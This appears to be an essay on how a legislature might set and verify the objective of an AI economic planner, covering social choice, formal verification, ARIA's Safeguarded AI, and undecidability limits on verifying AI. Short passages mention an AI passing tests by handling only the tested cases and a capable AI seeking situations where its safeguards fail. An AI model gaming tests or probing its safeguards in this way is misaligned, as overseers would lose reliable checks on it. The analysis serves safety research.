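Majority preferences can be inconsistent. Suppose three equal parties must choose whether the objective should favour the poor, future generations or clean air. The first party ranks them in that order. The second prefers future generations, then clean air, then the poor. The third prefers clean air, then the poor, then future generations. Two parties prefer the poor to future generations, two prefer future generations to clean air, and two prefer clean air to the poor. Whichever objective wins, a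 majority would have preferred another, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome.

Arrow's theorem does not rule out the planner's social welfare function, because the theorem covers only rules that use rankings. A social welfare function also uses how much each person gains or loses, and compares these amounts between people. The difficulty returns when people have to agree on how to make those comparisons. Parson's four numbers help with that because members can vote on them one at a time, and Duncan Black showed in 1948 that voting on a single number can avoid cycles. If every member has a favourite discount rate and prefers rates closer to it, the middle member's favourite beats any other rate in a straight vote. Cycles can return when members vote on all four numbers as a package.

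Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues more broadly that human values do not give an AI a single fixed target. People disagree about what the target should be. Their wants are hard to discover, as are the consequences of acting on them. Their values also change over time, and the AI may help to change them. If the planner taxed meat heavily for twenty years, a generation might grow up with little taste for it and approve of the tax. Their approval would be weak evidence that the tax had been right, because the tax had helped to produce it.

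I̶t is tempting to judge the planner by results instead.

Großmann warns that if nobody fixes the target beforehand, people can call almost any bad outcome unintended and blame the system for it. This is a good reason to write the objective down, even though it will be imperfect. His wider argument is weaker than he suggests when applied to a system like the planner, because legislatures already set speed limits and tax rates among people who disagree, and change them when opinion changes. Großmann also accepts that useful systems can pursue conflicting aims, as long as people keep choosing between those aims.

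### Correct outcomes and fair procedures

If people will go on disagreeing, it is unclear what would make an objective the right one. The philosopher John Rawls contrasted a criminal trial with a fair lottery. A jury can follow every rule and still get the verdict wrong, because the accused either did it or didn't, whereas the correct winner of a lottery is whoever the fair draw picks. People who think some discount rates are unjust to future generations however they are chosen treat the planner's objective like a verdict. Others treat it more like a lottery result and ask only whether the legislature chose it fairly.

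Gabriel's position in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) is closer to the second. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, not to identify the true ones. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed the idea in *A matter of principle?* (2025), which, according to Großmann, proposes aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process.

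The objection is correct, but moving the problem may still be progress. People who will never agree about abortion or taxes mostly agree that votes should be secret and counted honestly. Outsiders can also check whether a vote followed its rules, while nobody can check whether 2 percent is the true discount rate. The harder problem is that a procedure can leave people out. Future generations have the most at stake in the discount rate but no vote on it, and the neighbours who breathe the smelter's smoke cannot vote in the country that taxes it. A procedure can satisfy everyone who takes part and still be unfair to people who are left out, so some standard for outcomes is still needed.

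Agreement on principles also leaves a lot undecided. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the comparisons people label to train AI. A legislature might agree that polluters should pay and that the poor should not get poorer, but it would still have to decide whether a poor farm worker with an old diesel car should pay.

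*The means of prediction and the production function of AI* (Kasy, 2025) argues that AI is usually controversial because people disagree with its objective, not because it failed to achieve it. In practice, Kasy says, whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy sets the objective. He wants the people affected to have a say, for example through randomly selected panels, like juries, or a system that lets everyone vote on an issue or hand their vote to someone they trust. Parson would accept a citizens' jury too, or a statute that the legislature revises periodically.

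Kasy underrates the problem of systems that simply fail at their task. Most of the automated fraud findings made by Michigan's MiDAS were wrong, and choosing its objective more democratically would not have corrected them. But he is right that a vote on the objective means little if the people who run the computers can ignore it.

### A policy designed to win votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, DeepMind researchers Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried making the vote part of the objective. They had groups of four people play an investment game for real money. In each of ten rounds, players chose how many of their coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before the players got it back. One player received ten coins a round, and the other three received the same number or fewer. If the fund is split equally, each coin a player contributes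 returns only 0.4 coins to that player, so a player earns the most by keeping every coin and taking a share of what the others contribute.

The researchers recorded how people played and voted, and trained neural networks to imitate them. An AI then looked for the way to divide the fund that would win the most votes from these imitation players. The researchers tested the result on new people, added the new data and repeated the process. In the final tests, people played under two rival schemes and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

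The AI's scheme won 66.2 percent of the votes against equal shares and 60.8 percent against paying players in proportion to what they put in. It won 54.5 percent against its closest rival, which paid players according to the fraction of their own coins that they contributed, but had no reliable lead over this rival when the starting coins were most unequal. The two schemes were similar, except that the AI's returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. The AI's scheme also won 63.3 percent of the votes against payments designed by 61 people, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote.

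Three poorer players can always outvote one rich player, so a scheme designed to win votes might be expected to take heavily from the rich one. The researchers trained another AI on imitation players who cared only about their own winnings, and it did roughly that. The rich player stopped contributing, everyone ended up with less, and 57.2 percent of participants preferred the original scheme. The rich player's protection was the power to withhold coins that the others needed. Minorities in a real economy often have no such power, and a planner designed to win votes would have little reason to protect them. It would also have a reason to cut taxes just before an election. The researchers, not the players, chose a simple majority as the test.

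### Capturing the objective

Parson notes the irony that the planner is meant to tax away monopoly profits, yet the power to choose its objective would be a larger prize than all those monopolies combined. His safeguard is to leave only a few broad numbers to politics, which would probably make it hard to arrange a subsidy for one named company.

Whole industries could try to influence the choice of discount rate. Dams and nuclear plants cost a lot to build and pay off over decades, so their builders gain from a low rate. Gas plants are cheaper to build but expensive to run, so their owners gain from a high one. Both sides could fund research that supports the rate that benefits them, and the debate would look like a technical disagreement between economists. A legislature could make the stakes easier to see by publishing, before each vote, how the main taxes and projects would change at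 discount rates of 1, 2.5 and 4 percent.

Zheng and colleagues warned that someone could manipulate a future, larger version of their system to increase inequality and hide this behind the AI's results, and they called for code that outsiders can inspect. The planner's code would contain many choices that nobody had voted on. For instance, if an engineer valued each day of illness at the patient's wage, the planner would give a cleaner's asthma less weight than a banker's, no matter how much aversion to inequality the legislature had chosen.

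## Proving that a system meets its specification

Once engineers have turned the planner's objective into a formula, they can try to prove that the planner's decisions satisfy it. Other people can check such a proof without trusting the engineers, but the proof does not show that the formula is a good one.

### Tables and chairs

Suppose a small planner decides what an automated workshop makes. A table takes one hour of machine time and two planks, and a chair takes one hour and one plank. The workshop has 100 hours and 150 planks. The objective gives 3 points for each table and 2 for each chair. If x is the number of tables and y the number of chairs, the planner must maximize 3x + 2y while keeping x + y ≤ 100 and 2x + y ≤ 150.

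The planner proposes 50 tables and 50 chairs. This plan uses all the hours and all the planks, and it scores 250. The workshop's owner can confirm that in a minute, but she can't yet tell whether some other plan would score more. To convince her, the planner supplies two more numbers, a price of 1 for an hour and 1 for a plank. These are shadow prices, which nobody pays. They measure how much the best score would rise if the workshop had slightly more of each resource. She can use them as follows:

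- No plan can use more than 100 hours, so x + y is at most 100.
- No plan can use more than 150 planks, so 2x + y is at most 150.
- Multiplying each line by its price of 1 and adding them gives 3x + 2y, which is therefore at most 250.

Since 3x + 2y is the score, no plan can beat 250. The two prices are a certificate, which is evidence that others can check without trusting whoever produced it. The owner does not need to know how the planner found its plan, and a faulty planner could not fool her with made-up prices. If it set the prices at 1 for an hour and 0.5 for a plank, the sum would be 2x + 1.5y. That is less than the score, so a limit on the sum would not limit the score.

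The same check works for any linear program, a problem in which the score and the limits are all weighted sums. If a linear program has a best plan, there is always a set of prices that proves the plan is best. Finding those prices for a million goods may take a lot of computing, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

Now suppose the objective gives 2 points for a table and 3 for a chair. The best plan is 100 chairs and no tables, which scores 300. The shadow prices are 3 for an hour and 0 for a plank, because 50 planks are left over. Three times the hours used is 3x + 3y, which is at most 300. The score, 2x + 3y, is never more than 3x + 3y, so no plan can score above 300. This certificate is as valid as the other one, and the owner will find no mistake in it even if the town needs tables and gets none.

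The check also depends on the stock figures being accurate. If 30 of the 150 planks are rotten, the workshop cannot make 50 tables and 50 chairs, even though the arithmetic is correct.

### Kantorovich and the automated economy

The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming in 1939 as a way to plan production. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) applies this method to an economy in which no human takes part in production or management. The economy's objective is to maximise what people consume, with each good weighted by its market price. Goods that consumers never buy themselves, such as the engines that go into cars, are not counted directly.

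McAllester shows that a production plan passes a test called first-order optimality exactly when there are shadow prices for those intermediate goods at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit. In the workshop, with the original weights, a table is worth 3 points and uses an hour and two planks, which together cost 3, while a chair is worth 2 and costs 2, so both break even. With the new weights, a table is worth 2 but costs 3, so the planner makes none.

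This would let auditors check one process at a time. An inspector at a steel mill would need only the mill's inputs and outputs and the list of prices. McAllester concludes that central optimisation of this kind is essentially equivalent to a free market of profit-seeking agents.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for the workshop. In a linear program, the certificate proves that no other plan is better. In McAllester's economy, market prices change with the quantities produced, so the test shows only that small changes bring no immediate gain, and a very different plan might be much better. He also sets aside the unequal influence of rich and poor buyers, though he suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. The objective leaves out externalities such as smoke, so a plan could pass the test even if it made people nearby ill.

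### Guaranteed safe AI

Linear programs are unusually easy to certify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general scheme for AI systems whose failures could be dangerous. It combines a specification, a world model and a verifier, which produces evidence that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

Some specifications can be verified from the planner's program alone, while others also require a world model. The program is enough to prove that the tax on a loaf never exceeds ten cents, because the tax is part of the planner's output. Whether any household has to spend more than a fifth of its income on food depends on what happens after the planner acts, so proving that none does also requires a description of how bakers and shoppers respond to taxes.

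Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. The main differences are these:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Tests of increasing thoroughness, which may miss a failure |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 8 | A search that can stop, with a known limit on how much it has left uncovered |
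| 9 | A reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, which is zero if there is a full proof |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They regard only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Level 9 is enough when there is a formal proof, because people can rely on a small, simple program to check a proof they couldn't read themselves.

The world model can also vary in rigour, from assumptions hidden in training data to models formally verified against the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people could write an accurate enough model of the world economy by hand, and suggest that AI could write it as a readable program for human experts to audit. Where people's behaviour is too hard to predict, the model can allow a range of responses, and the verifier must show that the rule holds for all of them. For instance, it might prove that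 a fuel tax keeps pollution under a limit if drivers cut their fuel purchases by any amount from 10 to 50 percent. If the range is too wide, hardly any tax can be proven to meet the limit.

The verifier can also allow for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, and the planner provably obeys a rule in the model for n steps, then it obeys the rule in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, if the chance is one in a thousand each day, the probability over a year is at least 0.999^365, or about 69 percent, so even with a flawless proof the planner could have up to a 31 percent chance of breaking the rule.

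### The seL4 kernel

People can design a program so that they can prove things about it, even though no method can settle every question about every program. The best-known proof about a working program concerns seL4, a kernel, which is the core part of an operating system and controls access to the computer's memory and hardware. Researchers wrote an abstract description of what the kernel should do and proved that its C code always behaves as described. Later proofs covered security, including whether one program can read or alter another's data without permission. For some types of processor, the proofs also cover the binary code that the machine runs.

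The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof that the code follows its description has about 165,000 lines, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts the effort at about 22 person-years. Changes to the kernel also require work on the proofs, and adding one feature took about a person-year of repairs.

In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, attackers failed to break verified components such as seL4 on real systems, including a helicopter that could carry a crew.

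The seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. On ARM processors, the proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code, written in the processor's own instructions, are correct. They also assume that the hardware works and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code have put the kernel into the right initial state. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof of secrecy does not cover timing channels, through which an attacker can learn a secret from how long an operation takes.

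Such a list makes a system much easier to examine, because engineers know where to look for remaining faults. The project notes that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. The planner's list would be much longer than seL4's and would include assumptions such as "firms report their emissions honestly".

### Neural networks

The planner would probably also use neural networks, which are harder to verify. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Training, not a programmer, sets the strength of the connections between them, so a verifier cannot follow a programmer's reasoning as it could with seL4. But a trained network is a fixed formula, so a verifier can calculate limits on its output for a whole range of inputs.

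For example, a tiny network might take an input x between 0 and 1. One unit outputs x, another outputs 1 − x, and the network adds the two. The specification requires that the result never exceed 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so a verifier that bounds them separately gets an upper limit of 2, which is too high to prove the rule. It can then split the input range in half. When x is at most 0.5, the first unit is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so the sum is at most 1.5. When x is at least 0.5, the same limit holds with the units reversed. Together, the two cases prove the rule without the verifier having to work out that the result is always exactly 1.

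Many verifiers calculate limits and split cases like this, but there can be too many cases to check one by one. In a common type of network, each unit is either active or switched off, so 300 units could give as many as 2^300 combinations. The limits must be tight enough to rule out most of them at once.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of neural networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that one network would always advise a sharp right turn when another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. They also found inputs for which another network broke a rule it was supposed to follow.

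Researchers have since used verifiers on much larger networks. The 2022 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Contestants had to determine whether small changes to a picture, in some cases to a single pixel, could change the network's answer. Giving the same answer despite such changes is a much narrower property than being right. If a network mistakes a dog for a wolf, a verifier may still be able to prove that slight changes to the picture won't alter that answer.

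*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) finds that current ways of building verification into the training of systems that act in the world still depend on strong assumptions. Some need an accurate model of everything that affects safety. Others need complete equations for how the environment changes, or do not scale to large environments. An economy is large, and nobody has such a model or such equations for it.

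The planner's engineers could avoid part of this difficulty by verifying the system as a whole. Suppose a neural network proposes each tax, and a short conventional program reduces any tax on bread above ten cents to ten cents. Engineers can prove, without knowing anything about the network, that the final tax on bread never exceeds ten cents. They would still not know whether a tax of nine cents was right.

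### AI that writes proofs

Much of the cost of formal proof has been expert labour, which AI has started to reduce. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. They relied heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write the proofs, which came to about 1.6 million lines. The work, including building the framework, took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel.

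It is hard to say how much of the saving over seL4 was due to AI. The xv6 researchers had better proof tools than the seL4 team started with, and they did not prove that one program cannot leak data to another. But they covered start-up code and other low-level details that the seL4 proofs assume are correct, and nobody had designed xv6 with verification in mind. The researchers still had to do much of the thinking, including working out the overall plan and helping to design the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

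AI sometimes fails at such work. Earlier the same year, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported that two reasoning models failed to prove a sample theorem from seL4, even after several attempts to correct their errors.

When an AI produces a proof, people don't have to trust the AI. A proof checker, a much simpler program, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore did not inspect the 1.6 million lines. Proofs are also harder to game than tests, because a proof has to cover every case, while an AI can pass a test by writing a program that handles only the tested cases.

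But the checker can only confirm the statement people gave it. The main theorem about xv6 specifies which outputs are allowed when someone types a command, but does not require any output. A kernel that never produced any output would satisfy the theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich point to an ordinary run of the system to show that it does respond. The planner's bread rule has the same gap, because a planner that never changed any tax would satisfy it.

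The formal description of the hardware can be wrong as well. While verifying xv6, the researchers found a bug in the standard formal model of the processor. If they had missed it, they might have proved something about a processor that differs from the real one.

### Does the theorem mean what people think?

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in translating ordinary language into formal statements. Suppose the legislature wants one limit that no household's food bill will exceed. An AI might write this as "for every household, there is a limit that its food bill does not exceed", which allows a separate limit for each household. Since every bill is below some number, this version is true of any planner, and an AI could prove it immediately.

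*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mistake in a real project, in which mathematicians were translating a paper into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. One theorem in the paper needed a single constant that works in every case, but the Lean version let the constant vary from case to case. Lean can accept such a statement because it cannot compare it with the paper's intended meaning. It also accepts unfinished proofs that contain the placeholder "sorry", although it gives a warning.

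Venturim and colleagues built a tool called LeanTrail to look for both problems. An ordinary program searches each proof for unfinished steps, including any in earlier results that the proof relies on. A language model compares each theorem or definition in the paper with its likely counterparts in Lean. The model cannot affect the search for unfinished steps, so its mistakes about what a statement means cannot make an unfinished proof appear complete.

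The researchers tested LeanTrail on 98 theorems, definitions and other items from three projects, which two people familiar with Lean had already jointly classified. LeanTrail chose the correct category out of five for 91.8 percent of the items with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, and for 92.5 percent with GPT-6 Sol. These figures are inflated because 50 of the items had no counterpart, and the tool almost always recognised that. It misclassified roughly one in seven of the other 48.

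The two models also made different mistakes. Gemini's reports that an item was fully and correctly formalised were wrong 17.9 percent of the time. GPT-6 Sol's were never wrong, but it identified only 52.4 percent of the items that met this standard, compared with 85.7 percent for Gemini. Only seven items met it, so these percentages could be quite different in a larger test. For the planner, GPT-6 Sol's mistakes are preferable, since rejecting a faithful statement takes up some of a reviewer's time, while approving a wrong one could put a useless guarantee into law. Venturim and colleagues advise that a person should confirm every favourable result before anyone relies on it.

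A statute is often vague about what it requires, so reviewers might agree on what a formal rule means and still disagree about whether it is the rule the legislature passed. Mathematicians have an easier task because they can compare a formal statement with a paper.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is probably a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan for a "gatekeeper". AI would help experts build a mathematical model of a real system, such as an electricity grid, and specify what counts as safe. People would audit the model. AI would then train a controller and search for a proof that the controller keeps the risk below a stated limit. A checker would examine the proof before the controller went into use.

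ARIA has since cancelled the competition to choose a team for the machine-learning part of the plan. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models were improving faster than expected, and that Dalrymple, who ran the programme, thought many of the abilities it needed would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also dropped the next round of funding for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity its priority. Existing projects can finish, including one that is building mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains.

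Nora Ammann has taken over from Dalrymple, who stays on as an adviser. In her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she says the programme will close at the end of 2027. She considers it less likely than before that countries will agree in time to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. She also expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving. The programme is funding better ways for people to examine them.

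Ammann mentions macroeconomic models as a possible later use. She suggests that scientific models of this kind may have to be verified for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model of the economy does not contradict itself, but it can still be wrong about how much fuel people will buy after a tax rise. Even if the programme succeeds, it would therefore give the planner's builders better tools for writing and checking a model of the economy, but no proof that the model was correct.

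### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson questioned the whole approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about a physical machine is only as good as the model connecting the symbols to the machine. The dangers people fear most from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies, which he considered too complex to model well enough. Even with a good model, he argued, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to prove much about what happens next. He doubted that AI would solve these modelling problems in time. He also pointed out that people can download a program and check its proof, but a guarantee about a physical machine requires someone to keep inspecting it.

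Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to the claim that the world is too complex to model, arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works only if people know roughly how wrong the model might be. If they leave smuggling out of the model, for example, they may also leave out any uncertainty about it, and the guarantee could then be false.

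Another argument is that an AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, and that if AI can do this, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI may succeed by watching what happens and adjusting as it goes, much as a shopkeeper can run a profitable shop without an accurate model of the town. Even if the AI has a good model, people may not be able to read it and a verifier may not be able to use it.

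Dalrymple and colleagues also say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly. They are right, and this is a good reason to prefer a written model to a vague assurance. But it doesn't show that the guarantee will be strong enough to justify letting the planner run an economy.

The xv6 proof shows that AI can already do much of the work of proving properties of software. Dickson's doubts were mainly about modelling the physical world, which the proof does little to address. ARIA still treats his point about inspection as an open problem. Ammann wants people who receive a proof to have good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them, and the programme is funding research on how to provide that assurance.

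## What no general procedure can verify

The proofs about seL4, xv6 and the aircraft networks each concern one system. A legislature choosing between rival planners might prefer a general procedure that could take any planner's program and determine whether it obeys the law. Mathematicians showed decades ago that no such procedure can exist. Their result does not prove that verifying a particular advanced AI is impossible, though some recent papers conclude that it does.

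### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, as long as some programs have that property and others lack it. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it never taxes a loaf by more than ten cents. The theorem covers only behaviour, meaning which outputs a program gives for which inputs, so an inspector can always find out whether a program has more than a million lines by counting them.

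The theorem builds on the halting problem, which is to tell whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. For example, the program would run forever if the procedure predicted that it would stop. The procedure would therefore be wrong about this program.

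To see what this means for the planner, take any program Q and build a planner that works as follows:

- It puts a tax of five cents on every loaf, which the law allows.
- After each sale, it carries out one more step of Q in the background.
- If Q ever stops, it puts a tax of €100 on the next loaf, which the law forbids.

This planner obeys the law if and only if Q never stops. A procedure that could check every planner could therefore determine whether any given Q stops, which would solve the halting problem. Since no procedure can solve the halting problem, none can check every planner.

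For example, Q might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. Anyone who proved that this planner was lawful would also have proved the conjecture.

Inspectors who watch the planner can confirm that it imposes the forbidden tax, but not that it never will. If Q stops after a billion steps, they will see the tax if they watch long enough. Even after they have watched a billion sales without seeing it, the tax may still come later.

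### Finite computers

Rice's theorem applies to programs that can use unlimited memory. Real computers have limited memory, which makes the question decidable in principle. A computer with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states. If a program that receives no new input has not stopped after that many steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever.

This check is impractical because 2ⁿ is so large. A computer with 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 37 letters, has roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, while the observable universe has perhaps 10⁸⁰ atoms. Melo, Máximo and colleagues point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that checking a small computer this way would require a much bigger one, and checking that one would require a computer bigger still.

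Cleverer methods avoid going through every state, but they can also become too slow. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows moderately with its size, for example as the square of the size. If the time doubles with every unit added to a neural network, the problem soon takes too long to solve. Guy Katz and colleagues, who verified the aircraft networks, also proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm that a given input makes a network break a rule, but no known method quickly finds such inputs in every case.

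Großmann lists harder problems, including one that Pascal Bergsträßer and colleagues studied in 2026. They examined a simplified form of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and found that the memory needed to verify a simple property of such a network grows exponentially with the network's size in the worst case.

These results describe the worst case, and many actual cases are easier. The Reluplex verifier may have to split a problem in two for one unit after another, but *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that Reluplex often does not need these splits, which makes it efficient in practice.

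A law may also have to hold for an economy of any size. For a fixed number of firms, a computer could in principle check the law by going through every possibility. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no general procedure can check such laws for all finite sizes at once.

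### Does a small tolerance for error help?

People might accept a planner that is wrong once in a billion sales, but Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that verification would still be intractable. Yao's construction amounts to a planner that reads m yes-or-no facts about each sale and applies a logical formula to them. The planner sets a lawful tax if the formula is true and a forbidden one if it is false, so it is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for every combination of facts. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, which means that one counterexample is enough to show that it isn't, but no known method can quickly confirm every formula that is.

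If the formula is false for a single combination, and all combinations are equally likely, the planner's error rate is 1 in 2ᵐ. Yao's proof therefore covers only tolerances below that. With 30 facts, 2ᵐ is more than a billion, so a tolerance of one in a billion is too loose for the proof to apply. With 29 facts the proof applies, but an ordinary computer could try all of the roughly 537 million combinations. The theorem is correct, but it does not support Yao's conclusion that a tolerance of one in a billion is out of reach for any sufficiently complex system.

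### Sound, complete and fast

A sound verifier never approves a bad system, and a complete one never rejects a good system. Anyone can build a verifier with two of the three qualities people want:

| Verifier | Sound | Complete | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every planner | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approves every planner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tries every possible input, if there are finitely many | Yes | Yes | No |

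In *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no verifier can have all three if it must also cover every possible input. Gumbau Mezquita derives a similar trade-off for finite systems. For programs with unlimited memory, Rice's theorem implies that no verifier can even be both sound and complete. For finite systems, the result depends on the widely held but unproven belief that the hard problems described above have no fast solution.

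Practical verifiers face the same trade-off. For the tiny network in the previous section, the quick check was sound but could not prove a rule that was true, and splitting the input range took more work. Agarwal's example of a fast but unsound method is scoring an AI with a model of human preferences, because the model can give a bad system a high score.

For a system as powerful as the planner, completeness is the best quality to give up. A sound verifier that cannot decide should reject, and the builders can then try another design. This can mean many rejections. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tests a certificate for how much edits to a text can change a language model system's numerical representation of it. The certificate is sound, but it requires a mathematical condition that held for 98 to 100 percent of long paragraphs and only 20 to 30 percent of short queries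 designed to cause trouble. A city that relied on it would have no guarantee for most of those short queries.

### Finite observations

Agarwal also argues that no finite set of observations can certify how a system will behave on an unlimited range of inputs. Suppose auditors examine the planner's taxes on 10,000 sales and find them all lawful. Another planner could set the same taxes on those sales and a forbidden one on some other sale, and the auditors could not tell the two apart. Gumbau Mezquita extends this to a system that changes over time. Even if the auditors add new tests every month, there is a possible series of planners that passes all the tests each month but always breaks the law in some case the tests don't cover.

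This argument is sound for auditors who can only query a system, but it does not cover auditors who can read the program. For example, the proof about the tiny network covered all of the infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1 by examining two cases. The argument also shows only that a bad planner that gives the same answers could exist, not how likely the auditors are to be examining one.

The first version of Agarwal's paper, from March 2026, adds that two systems could give the same output for every possible input and still differ in alignment because they work differently inside. The evidence is weak because it concerns systems that behave alike in training but differently afterwards, so their outputs do not match for every input. Two planners that would set the same taxes in every possible situation would do the same good and harm.

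### From every system to this one

Yao, Agarwal, Gumbau Mezquita and Großmann all published their papers as preprints, which authors can post before peer review. The classical theorems they use are well established, but some of their conclusions go much further. Yao calls perfect AI safety through machine learning logically impossible. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that better engineering will never produce a general AI that people can verify as safe. Großmann's second claim is that alignment is "not solvable", meaning that even if people agree on a target, nobody can generally guarantee that a complex AI will meet it in open-ended conditions.

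Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but people can still prove things about a particular program. For example, if a planner charges five cents on every loaf and does nothing else, its builders can prove in one line that it never charges ten.

Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify, but he replies that a general guarantee has to cover the worst case. Yao similarly argues that a capable AI may search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. But Großmann conflates two kinds of worst case. A guarantee for the planner has to cover the worst input that the planner might meet, but not the worst planner that anyone might write, because the builders choose which planner to write.

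Some planners are lawful, but the verifier cannot prove it. Suppose Q searches for a contradiction in the verifier's axioms. If the axioms are consistent, Q never stops and the planner is lawful. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the verifier cannot prove that this planner is lawful and has to reject it. Rejecting it loses little, since nobody needs such a planner.

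### Building the planner together with its proof

Melo and colleagues also begin with Rice's theorem but draw a more useful conclusion. They propose starting with a few parts that have the required property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and people can build any number of them.

For example, suppose every part of the planner outputs a tax between zero and ten cents, and engineers may combine parts only by averaging two outputs or taking the larger or smaller one. Then nobody has to analyse the finished program to know that it sets a tax between zero and ten cents, however large it is.

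This method restricts which designs the engineers can use. They cannot add two outputs together, because two outputs of eight cents would total sixteen, which is over the ten-cent limit. This rules out every planner that adds outputs, including some that would never exceed the limit, a few of which might set better taxes. The seL4 developers accepted a similar restriction.

Melo and colleagues also describe filtering the output. A separate program checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default, like the cap on the bread tax in the previous section. This works with any model that is certain to produce an answer, but it slows the system, and the default may be a poor answer. Someone also has to write the checking program, which is the hardest part for most of what people want from the planner.

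The guarantee can also disappear when a system acts repeatedly. A language model that writes one answer of limited length always finishes, but an agent that keeps calling the model until its task is done may not. If the filter checks answers one at a time, it does not check their combined effect. The monthly limit on bread prices had the same weakness. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the whole system to stop after a fixed number of steps. The system's properties are then decidable if its inputs are also limited in size, but checking those properties may still take too long. The planner also could not run for years without a restart.

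### A planner that changes itself

The planner would need updates, and it might write them itself. Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification as a rule that turns each program into a successor. He proves that if a rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether it and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. Rice's theorem applies because keeping the same status under the rule is a property of a program's behaviour.

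Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that, even if people know the present version is safe, no procedure can determine whether the next one will be. His own example shows that this does not follow. In that example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule deletes every answer except the one for input 0, so the next version is never safe. Anyone who knows that the present version is safe therefore also knows that the next one will not be. The problem is undecidable only because the procedure must also determine whether the present version is safe.

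For some kinds of self-modification, though, no general procedure can determine whether the next version of a system is safe, even when everyone knows that the present version is. Suppose each planner in a group charges five cents on every loaf and stores its own program Q without running it. All of these planners are lawful today. If the next version of each planner runs its Q and charges €100 when Q halts, then deciding which of the next versions are lawful means solving the halting problem, which no general procedure can do.

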